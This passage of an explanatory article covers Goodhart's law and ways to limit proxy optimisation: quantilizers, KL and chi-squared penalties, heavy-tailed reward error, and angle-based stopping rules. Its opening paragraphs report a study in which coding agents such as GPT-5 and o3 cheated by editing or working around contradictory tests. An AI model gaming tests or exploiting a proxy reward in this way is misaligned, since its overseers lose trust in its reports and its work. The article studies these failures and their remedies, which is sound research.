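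Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, honest tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped the test edits, though not the other tricks. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the same prompt, an earlier OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time.

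As a repair, Zhong and colleagues also let the agents end the task by flagging it for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An honest agent that can't meet the floor can acceptably flag the task instead, and programmers can offer this option without knowing which tests are wrong.

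## When does staying close to known behaviour protect the true objective?

How well a cap works depends on how accurately the designers guess the point at which raising V starts to harm the true objective. Designers who can't make that guess may still know a lot about how people usually run a factory, trade shares or answer questions. They can keep the agent close to that behaviour and have it use V to choose among the options that remain.

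### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into an algorithm, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper that MIRI had announced the previous November. It needs a base distribution, such as all the plans a human manager might propose, weighted by how likely the manager is to propose each one. It also needs a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then takes three steps:

- It ranks the policies by V.
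- It keeps the highest-ranked ones until together they hold a share q of the base probability.
- It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 0.05, for example, the agent could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution and pick one at random from the 50 with the highest V. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always choosing the plan with the highest V among those in the base distribution.

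The safety bound follows from one observation. If the base gives a policy π the probability b(π), the quantilizer gives it either b(π)/q or less, because it divides the probabilities of the policies it keeps by q and drops the rest. Let c(π) be any cost that is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(π) c(π) ≤ Σ [b(π)/q] c(π) = (base distribution's expected cost) / q,

where Q(π) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing π. Suppose the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, and the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then has an expected cost of at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, or one disaster in fifty.

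The proof doesn't use V, so the bound holds even if V carries no information about U, and the objection about mutual information doesn't apply. If V were random, the quantilizer would cause disasters about as often as the base distribution does. If V ranked every disastrous policy first, the chance of disaster would be exactly 0.02, so the bound is the best possible. The safety comes from the base distribution, so somebody has to know that familiar behaviour rarely ends in disaster.

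The bound also covers policies that nobody has thought of. In the nail factory, an agent that knew the rods were a failure could move on to the fences. Suppose one in a billion of the schemes that managers propose would strip the world of metal, by any method. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 will choose such a scheme at most one time in 50 million, however hard it searches for unusual schemes. Similarly, MIRI pointed out that although a satisficer might build a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so if people rarely do.

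Taylor also showed that no other method achieves a higher expected V with the same protection. To keep every possible cost within 1/q times its base level, the bound must hold even for a cost that falls on a single policy, so an agent can't make any policy more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. It gets the most V by making the highest-ranked policies as likely as that limit allows.

### Harms that the bound lets through

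The bound is the expected harm under the base distribution divided by q. If people cause a disaster one time in ten, q = 0.05 gives a limit of 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

A base distribution can also look harmless because its large gains and losses cancel. Suppose that, relative to doing nothing, half of all familiar policies change U by +100 and half by −100. Picking one at random breaks even on average. But the bound depends only on the losses, which average 50 across all the policies, so with q = 0.5 it allows an expected loss of 100. The loss reaches 100 if V ranks the harmful half first. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, along with repeated decisions.

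Repetition is a problem because some harms arise only when many choices coincide. Suppose a human trader sells a certain stock in 5% of hours, and twenty automated traders each use q = 0.05 to choose an action in the same hour. If V ranks selling first, all twenty sell. Each is 20 times as likely to sell as the human, which is within the bound. But twenty humans deciding independently would all sell in the same hour only about once in 10²⁶ hours. If it takes twenty simultaneous sales to crash the market, the crash has gone from practically impossible to certain. A single agent that quantilizes twenty successive decisions can produce the same result.

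If the harms of independent decisions add up, the factor stays at 1/q, because each decision's expected harm rises by at most that factor. If the harm depends on how decisions combine, the designers can restore the bound by quantilizing complete plans, or the joint plan of all twenty traders. Doing so gives up much of V and requires a base distribution over joint plans, which is harder to obtain than a record of individual trades.

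### Choosing q

Armstrong doubts that anyone can set q in a principled way. In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, he accepts that the two extremes, a random agent and a maximiser, are easy to predict. In between, U might fall steeply once q drops below some value in one possible world, while in another the agent achieves little until q is lower than that.

For instance, suppose that in world A the top 1% of policies by V are disasters and the rest are fine, while in world B only the top 1% do any good. At q = 0.01, the agent always causes a disaster in A. At q = 0.1, it causes a disaster 10% of the time in A and does no good 90% of the time in B. No q works well in both worlds, so the designers need to know which world they are in to choose q well.

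They can at least choose the q with the best guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, writes the bound in terms of the error. Suppose V never underrates a policy, so W is zero or negative everywhere, and overrates policies by at most k on average under the base distribution. Treating the overestimate as the cost gives

expected U ≥ expected V − k/q.

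Suppose V is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and k is 0.02. The quantilizer's expected V is then 1 − q/2.

| q | Expected V | Largest possible overestimate, k/q | Guaranteed U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), which is 0.2 here. Choosing q from a mistaken estimate of k lowers the guarantee fairly little. If k were really 0.08, a q of 0.2 would guarantee 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the best choice, 0.4.

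Estimating k is easier than finding the turning point of V, because it only requires people to judge policies they already know and can feasibly try. Rare disasters make estimation harder, because testers need about 3,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a thousand. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* makes the related proposal of deriving the agent's whole distribution over policies from a proven limit on how far a learned proxy errs on familiar cases. The result is often a quantilizer.

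None of this fully answers Armstrong, because the q with the best guarantee may be far from the q with the best results. In world B, choosing q cautiously gives up nearly all the good the agent could do.

### Quantilizers against imitation

Carey also worked out when quantilizing is the right choice. If V never underrates a policy, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If V can underrate policies without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximisation or pure imitation. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee, because errors that cancel under the base may stop cancelling once the agent departs from it, as the +100 and −100 policies illustrate.

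He then compared quantilizers with an imitator and a trained maximiser in three simulated tasks. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but V rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot should hop forwards, but V rewards it for leaning forwards. The third is a pinball game in which V is the score, and the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The base distributions came from recordings of people playing, with between 380 and 3,835 recordings per task.

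The maximisers exploited V in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the car task and in pinball, the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey notes that his quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited sample of play, so they only approximated the algorithm in the theorem. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since 1% of 380 recordings is about four.

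### A small KL divergence can hide a large change

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback they usually penalise KL divergence instead, and train the model to maximise

expected V − β × (KL divergence from the base policy),

where the base policy is the model before this training and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the objective in Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues, with the weight on the other term.

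For an agent with probabilities P(π) and a base with probabilities b(π), the KL divergence is Σ P(π) ln[P(π)/b(π)], the average over the agent's choices of the logarithm of how many times as likely each policy is under the agent as under the base. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes every policy it might choose 20 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. An agent that follows the base 99% of the time and otherwise chooses one particular policy with a base probability of one in a billion makes that policy ten million times as likely, yet its divergence is only about 0.15 nats, a twentieth of the quantilizer's. Its divergence is small because the logarithm of ten million is only about 16, and the average gives that value a weight of just 1%.

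A limit on KL divergence protects U if U lies between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats can change expected U by at most √(K/2), whatever V is. For K = 0.15, this bound is about 0.27. At 2 nats it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. The inequality doesn't apply if U or V is unbounded.

### Unbounded V at vanishing KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail badly when V has no upper limit. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. If V is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target, some policy reaches it in expected V with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

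The construction starts with a high threshold t. Let F(t) be the probability that V exceeds t under the base policy, and let c be the agent's target gain in expected V.

- Raise the chance of a V above t from F(t) to c/t, by making all the outcomes above t more likely in the same proportion. Scale down the rest to make room.
- Each outcome above t contributes more than t, and together they occur c/t of the time, so they add at least c to expected V. Scaling down the rest costs almost nothing when t is large.
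- The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/F(t)). Because V is heavy-tailed, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

Since c can be any number, there is no limit to expected V. For a numerical example, suppose the base policy's V exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³, for every t above 1, so that its expected V is 1.5. Letting the chance of a V above t shrink slightly more slowly than 1/t, as t^(−0.8), makes expected V climb while the divergence falls:

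| Threshold, t | Base policy's chance of exceeding it | Agent's chance | Expected V | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% | 7.5 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 25 | 0.00047 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0000063% | 96 | 0.0000028 |

The agent in the last row behaves like the base policy in all but one case in 16 million, and gets nearly all its expected V from that one case.

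The effect on U depends on U's own tails. Kwa and colleagues show that if U is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), its expected value approaches the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. The "catastrophe" in their title is thus an enormous V with U roughly unchanged. If U's losses were heavy-tailed, the same construction could produce an arbitrarily large loss in U with only a tiny divergence.

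The proof also applies to language models, because a model builds its reply one piece at a time, with no chance events in between, and V depends only on the finished text. It shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that V and the divergence would both grow large. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model trained this way can raise V by producing better replies, exploiting the proxy more often, or exploiting it more severely. When V is already very high, more severe exploitation raises V with less added divergence than better replies do, so they expect U to end up near the base policy's level.

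Capping V for each outcome would prevent all of this, since a bounded quantity can't be heavy-tailed. But a cap can introduce its own error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped score would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the penalty does work

The same paper has a positive result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of U. If U is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, expected U under the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

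When all the averages involved are finite, the best policy multiplies base probabilities by e^(V/β), as in Theorem 3. Since V = U − W, that factor equals e^(U/β) × e^(−W/β). If W is independent of U, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of U, so the agent raises expected U exactly as much as it would by maximising U directly with the same β. For instance, when U and W are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, expected U rises by 1/β. Part of the agent's divergence only makes errors that raise V more likely, but this doesn't reduce the gain in U.

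It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of U. In a case adapted from Kwa and colleagues, U is standard normal. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 when U is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. All the tails are light and V is right on average. Yet a very high V comes most easily from a middling U with a large error, so expected U levels off at 1 however weak the penalty becomes.

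Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, the networks that supply V in this kind of training. They used both to score 30,000 random strings, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one set of random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a chat model which produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, while its average score would rise by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely in these two models, but the measurements are of V, and the error in V can in principle have heavier tails than V itself.

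Light tails are probably not enough for KL penalties to make these models safe to optimise. Experiments with other reward models have found that true performance eventually falls, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors are probably not independent of U.

### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption of independence and require only a correlation. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, the true objective U is the total commuting time with its sign reversed, and the proxy V is the average speed. The two are clearly correlated under normal driving. A maximiser of V parks the self-driving cars across the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows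 freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Under one definition, a proxy has correlation r with the true objective U over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to a lower U than the base policy achieves.

They measure the distance from the base policy with the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead of the KL divergence. To calculate it, they divide the new policy's probability of reaching each situation and action by the base policy's, subtract 1, square the result, and average these squares under the base policy. Squaring gives large ratios much more weight than taking logarithms does. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 has a χ² of 19. The agent that takes a one-in-a-billion policy 1% of the time has a χ² of about 100,000, even though its KL divergence is smaller than the quantilizer's.

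If u and v are the policy's gains in expected U and V over the base, each measured in standard deviations under the base, the guarantee is

u ≥ (1/r) × [v − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

We can prove the result by rescaling U and V to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base. If their correlation is r, then V equals r times U plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So if V gains v, r times the gain in U must be at least v − √((1 − r²) χ²), and dividing by r gives the result.

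The table applies the formula to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, where V is normally distributed under the base distribution. Gains are in standard deviations.

| q | Gain in V | √χ² | Guaranteed change in U if r = 0.5 | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.00 | −0.66 | +0.25 | +0.59 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 4.36 | −3.42 | −0.69 | +0.18 |

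A positive entry guarantees that U will improve, which Taylor's bound never does, but an entry is positive only when the correlation is strong and the selection is mild. With r = 0.5, the formula guarantees no improvement at any of these values of q. Guaranteeing a benefit therefore requires a substantial link between V and U, although harm can be limited without one. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't ensure that an improvement is possible. However, designers who know r can measure v and estimate χ² for a trained policy, and if the right-hand side is positive, U has improved.

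The χ² penalty compares both the situations policies reach and the actions they take there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, V gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee anything about U in general. The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but differ for agents that act over many steps.

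They tested the penalties in five settings, training each version five times. The table gives the median U. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | V maximised, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on U itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
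| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering (toy world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Maximising V without a penalty always produced a worse policy than the base policy, while adding the χ² penalty always produced a better one. In glucose control, the χ² penalty achieved most of the possible improvement, while the ordinary penalty achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty missed most of the possible improvement, probably because the good policies there differ a lot from the base policy.

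These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at its best strength, which they found by measuring U. The strength recommended by their theory is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of V, so designers without access to U would need a good estimate of r. The χ² penalties did work over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, which should make a rough estimate less dangerous.

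### When the base policy is itself a guess

All these results take the base policy as given. In practice, developers can't consult a trusted person at every step, so they use a model that predicts what that person would do. Michael Cohen and colleagues have argued that a KL penalty towards such a model is much less reliable than one towards the person it imitates.

Suppose the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs several hypotheses about the person and updates them as it observes more behaviour. In some unfamiliar situation, it gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person would carry out a certain harmful plan from start to finish. The real person never would, so a policy that carries out the plan has infinite KL divergence from the person. But its divergence from the imitator is only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, whether the plan has a hundred steps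 or a million. The first harmful steps add most of that divergence, but they also raise the probability the imitator gives to the harmful hypothesis, so the later steps add almost none.

A careful imitator has to remain uncertain about situations it hasn't seen, and this uncertainty lets the harmful plan stay close enough to the imitator's behaviour to be allowed. A quantilizer that chose among complete plans would do better, since with q = 0.05 it could select this plan at most one time in 50,000. It would lose that protection if it quantilized step by step.

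### How far can training go before U falls?

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result as gold reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then declining. During the rise, doubling the gain therefore takes about four times the divergence.

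Later work suggests that this pattern occurs under more than one training method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high divergence for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without building a separate reward model. But the divergence at which the decline begins varies between models, so a developer can't assume that a limit that is safe for one is safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that doesn't penalise divergence from the original model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily away from their starting points without immediately collapsing, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model in the same family over-optimised severely at a similar divergence.

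Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. In their model, the U of every possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developers have M comparisons between replies, and a fraction p of all replies are relevant to a given prompt, then no method can raise expected U by more than

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

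where K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. The divergence limits the gain when K is small, and the data limit it when K is large. At a K of 2 nats the limit is two standard deviations, and at 8 nats it is four, provided there are enough data.

Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and doubling that would take a pM of about 8 trillion. Under the model's rule for how far an agent should depart from the base, K grows in line with ln(pM). For a pM of 1,000, that suggests a K of about 7 nats, the divergence of a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

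One experiment tested the dependence on data by using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and training much smaller proxies on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each of 128 new prompts had 8,192 replies. For many values of N, the experiment measured the gold score of the reply that the proxy ranked highest among N replies. The peak gold score rose with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish it from the square root, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when about a third of the comparisons were wrong.

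Aouad and colleagues selected among existing replies or reweighted them, and did not train a model against the proxy. They list such training, and tests with human preferences, as future work. Their rule for K also comes from a model in which U is normally distributed and no reply is disastrous. The rule gives the point at which further optimisation stops helping, but rare, very harmful replies can become too likely well before then.

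## Which assumptions about the proxy's error make a restriction work?

Aouad and colleagues' model contains no disastrous replies, which let them calculate when further optimisation stops helping. Every such guarantee needs some assumption about the error W, since the no-free-lunch theorems show that without one, nothing an agent learns about one policy applies to another. Four assumptions are precise enough to support a proof: V is close to U everywhere, V points in nearly the same direction as U, the agent has few policies to choose from, or extreme errors are rare. Designers need to know very different things to use each one.

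### A proxy that is close everywhere

Suppose V is never more than e away from U at any policy. An agent that maximises V then gets a U within 2e of the best possible. If π* is the proxy maximiser and πᵤ is the policy with the highest U, then

U(π*) ≥ V(π*) − e ≥ V(πᵤ) − e ≥ U(πᵤ) − 2e.

The first and last steps hold because U and V differ by at most e, and the middle step holds because no policy has a higher V than π*. The loss can reach 2e. If e is 1, one policy may have a U of 10 and another a U of 8 while both have a V of 9, so maximizing V may select the second policy and lose 2.

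John Wentworth makes this argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), a post on the theory behind AI alignment, and concludes that Goodhart problems concern generalisation, not approximation. A proxy V that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm. In real cases, V is usually accurate in one region and badly wrong outside it. In the nail factory, V is off by 50 at the default and by a million at the proxy maximiser. The smallest valid error bound e is therefore a million, and a guarantee of losing at most two million nails is worthless.

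The proof also works within any restricted set of policies. If V stays within e of U throughout the set, maximising V loses at most 2e of U compared with the best policy in the set. A constant error causes no loss, because it doesn't change how V ranks the policies. In the two-goods example (U = x + 2y, V = x), the error W is 20 at every policy up to V = 10, so an agent with a cap of 10 finds the best policy. Beyond that point W shrinks, reaching 0 at V = 20.

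To use this guarantee, designers must know a region where V is close to U at every policy. Closeness on average is not enough, as Cross and colleagues showed with a proxy that was wrong about one state in a million.

### Zero correlation and zero information

Wentworth thinks people can sometimes find a measure that works everywhere. In his example, engineers worry that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leak and the signals. Correlation detects only linear relationships, so an adversary can recover the signals from more complicated statistics. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero, yet the leak reveals whether the signal was 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. If the engineers achieve zero mutual information between the leak and the signals,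 no adversary can learn anything about the signals from the leak.

One commenter objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, and that the true value is never exactly zero. Wentworth answered with the 2e argument that an approximation is fine if it holds everywhere. Mutual information meets this condition. For example, if the leak carries 0.0002 nats about a fair coin toss, Pinsker's inequality implies that any adversary can guess the result correctly at most 51% of the time. But small leaks add up over repeated use, so the engineers have to limit the total.

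The objector replied that physical hardware is a black box, so engineers have only a finite sample of its behaviour. Another commenter disagreed, because engineers know how the device works and can put a thick enough lead wall around it. The objector then said he was mostly complaining about the example, since hiding signals from an adversary resembles containing a hostile AI, whereas the hope is to build one that shares its designers' aims. The other commenter agreed, and conceded that the post doesn't argue that anyone can find an equally exact formula for alignment. The example shows that robust measures exist for some goals, and secrecy is an unusually easy goal to define.

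### The angle between two rewards

A proxy can be badly wrong about some policies and still be safe to optimize up to a point. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove this for Markov decision processes in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In these simplified worlds, an agent is always in one of finitely many states. At each step it picks an action, and both its reward and the probabilities of moving to each next state depend on the current state and that action. Later rewards are usually discounted by a fixed factor per step.

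Each policy can be described by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted at the same rate as later rewards. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and summing gives the policy's expected total reward. If we treat the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point in space, and each reward function is a direction in which the total rises. The points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random.

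The angle θ between the directions for U and V measures how much U and V disagree. It is taken after removing any part of the rewards that adds the same amount to every policy. U and V rank all policies identically when θ is 0°, and moving straight along V leaves U unchanged when θ is 90°.

Suppose an agent starts from a random policy inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises V fastest. If θ is below 90°, U rises at first. When the path hits a face, the agent has to turn because there are no policies beyond it. It slides along the face, gaining V more slowly, and U may now fall. Each new face can turn the path again. The gain in V never speeds up again, so U becomes more likely to fall as the agent goes on.

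This picture also gives a stopping rule. If the agent's direction of travel makes an angle a with V, its gain in V is proportional to cos a. The direction for U is at most θ away from V, so it is at most a + θ away from the agent's. U can fall only if a + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as

cos a < sin θ.

The agent should therefore stop when its gain in V per unit of movement would drop below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along V. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is right.)

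If the angle is at most θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5. The table shows an invented path with three straight legs and gives all changes per unit of movement.

| Leg | Gain in V | Worst possible change in U | Best possible change in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | +0.87 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.25 | +0.96 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.11 | +0.80 |

The agent stops after the second leg because the third would lower some true objective within 30° of V. But the third leg would raise another objective within the same angle by 0.80, so the designers may give up a large gain in exchange for the guarantee.

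### A small angle with a large error

A commenter on a forum post about the result, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a limit on the angle already assumes the proxy approximates the true objective, whereas in real Goodhart cases the approximation breaks down completely in some regimes.

A small angle between the true objective U and the proxy V still allows V to be completely wrong about some policies. Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of 10,000 buttons. Half are worth +1 to the designers and half −1. V matches U except that one of the bad buttons has a value of 1.01. The angle between U and V is just over 1°, yet an agent that maximises V presses that bad button every time and scores −1 on U per press, the lowest possible.

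The stopping rule prevents this. Starting from random presses, the agent increases V until it has given up all the other bad buttons. It then chooses almost evenly among 5,000 good buttons and one bad one, which gives a U of about 0.9996. Favouring the bad button from here would raise V at about a ten-thousandth of the original rate. The agent stops because the rule requires at least about a fiftieth of that original rate.

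The objection is stronger when the breakdown is widespread. If V reverses the values of 1,000 buttons, the angle is about 37°. If it reverses half of them, the angle is 90°, and following V no longer raises U.

### What early stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues also limit how much U the agent misses. With both rewards scaled to length 1, their bound is

(highest possible U) − (U at the stopping point) ≤ D − d cos θ.

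D is the greatest distance between any two policies, and d is the distance between the agent's starting and stopping points. No two policies can differ in U by more than D, and moving a distance d straight along V raises U by d cos θ, so the agent misses at most D − d cos θ of the possible gain in U. If D is 10, d is 6 and θ is 30°, that is about 4.8. But the proof counts all movement as movement along V, which is true only until the path first turns. After that, the bound can understate how much the agent misses.

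Their experiments used randomly generated worlds with 2 to 512 states, square grids, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip over, and branching trees. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, used one as U, and blended in increasing amounts of the other to make a series of proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, U rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased.

The stopping rule prevented every one of these declines, but it also lowered U by an average of between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of world, with the largest losses in the cliff grids. In the random worlds the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs account for most of the average loss. Even among runs in which U would have declined, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helped only if the decline would have exceeded about a fifth of U's full range, although individual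 runs varied widely around that line.

Designers who use the rule need an upper limit on θ. Setting it too high wastes some of the possible gain, but setting it too low can remove the protection entirely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by comparing V with expensive expert judgements. This is difficult because experts can miss rare errors. In the button example, experts who checked 100 buttons at random would have a 99% chance of missing the bad one. The angle would still be small in that example, but it would not be small if those few mistakes carried very large rewards.

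### Few policies to choose from

The stopping rule controls how far an agent follows V. A stricter requirement is that raising V never lowers U, however the agent raises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. V is hackable on a set of policies if it ranks some policy A above a policy B while U ranks B above A. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a V that scores every policy the same is unhackable but useless.

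Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always commits to a definite set of rooms.

That second proxy also fails if the robot can act at random. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads but does nothing on tails, its expected V and expected U are both 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen has a V of 0 and a U of 1, so the coin-toss policy has the higher V but the lower U.

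Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are available in a Markov decision process, the proxy V is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective U does, or if one of the two is constant. If U and V increase in different directions, some small change in policy raises V and lowers U, and an agent can make that change from any policy that has room to move in every direction. Setting a high minimum for V doesn't prevent this. The policies within any positive distance of the best V still include some with room to move in every direction, so the theorem applies to them too.

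The result reverses when there are finitely many policies. For any U, and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-constant V that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as U does. We can find one by gradually rotating U's direction towards a reward that reverses one of U's comparisons. Just before the first comparison reverses, two policies that U ranks differently must tie. The reward at that point is a suitable V because it reverses none of U's comparisons.

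The theorem doesn't guarantee that a short list of policies is safe, because it constructs a V to suit a given U, whereas designers have a V and don't know U. The proxies it constructs also depend on ties between policies. If neither U nor V has any ties, V is unhackable only when the two rankings are identical. Skalse and colleagues found that, in a world with two states and two actions, rewards can produce 12 strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. If U has one of these rankings, a V with any of the other 11 is hackable.

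Designers can show that a given V is unhackable on a given list of policies only if they know how U ranks those policies. If the list is short enough for people to rank, they can pick the best policy themselves.

A short list of plans drawn from familiar behaviour offers some protection, for the same reason a quantilizer does. If designers draw 20 plans at random from a base distribution and the agent picks the one with the highest V, its chance of picking a disaster is at most 20 times the chance that a single random draw is a disaster. This holds even if V is hackable.

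Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts any behaviour with a low V and a high U, even one the agent would never come across. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that V would undervalue doing so. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice, and their theorem doesn't establish how often it will.

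### Thin tails and independent errors

If extreme errors are rare enough, designers may not need to restrict the agent. In the simplest model, the proxy V equals the true objective U plus an overestimate, −W, that is independent of U. The agent picks at random among policies with V above a threshold, and stronger optimisation means a higher threshold.

A high V can come from a high U, a large overestimate or some of each. If U and the overestimate are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and add up to 6, an even split is about 8,000 times as likely as getting all 6 from one of them, because two moderately unusual values are far more common than one extreme value. So as V rises, U rises too.

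With heavy tails, an uneven split between U and the overestimate is more likely than an even one. Suppose each has a probability density proportional to exp(−√|x|) and they add up to 100. One of them supplying all 100 is about 60 times as likely as an even split. If the overestimate has the heavier tail, it makes up nearly all of V when V is highest, and expected U falls back to its average over all policies.

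El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases of this model. The table gives the expected U in examples of the same kind. U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the overestimate's standard deviation is one tenth of U's. Across all policies, U and V have a correlation of 0.995. In the last column, the chance that the overestimate exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x³.

| Threshold on V | Normal overestimate | Exponential overestimate | Power-law overestimate |
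|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

In the exponential case, each extra unit of overestimate makes policies rarer by the same factor. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it therefore reduces the number of acceptable policies at every level of U by the same factor, and the distribution of U among them stays the same. Further optimisation then neither helps nor harms, which is called weak Goodhart.

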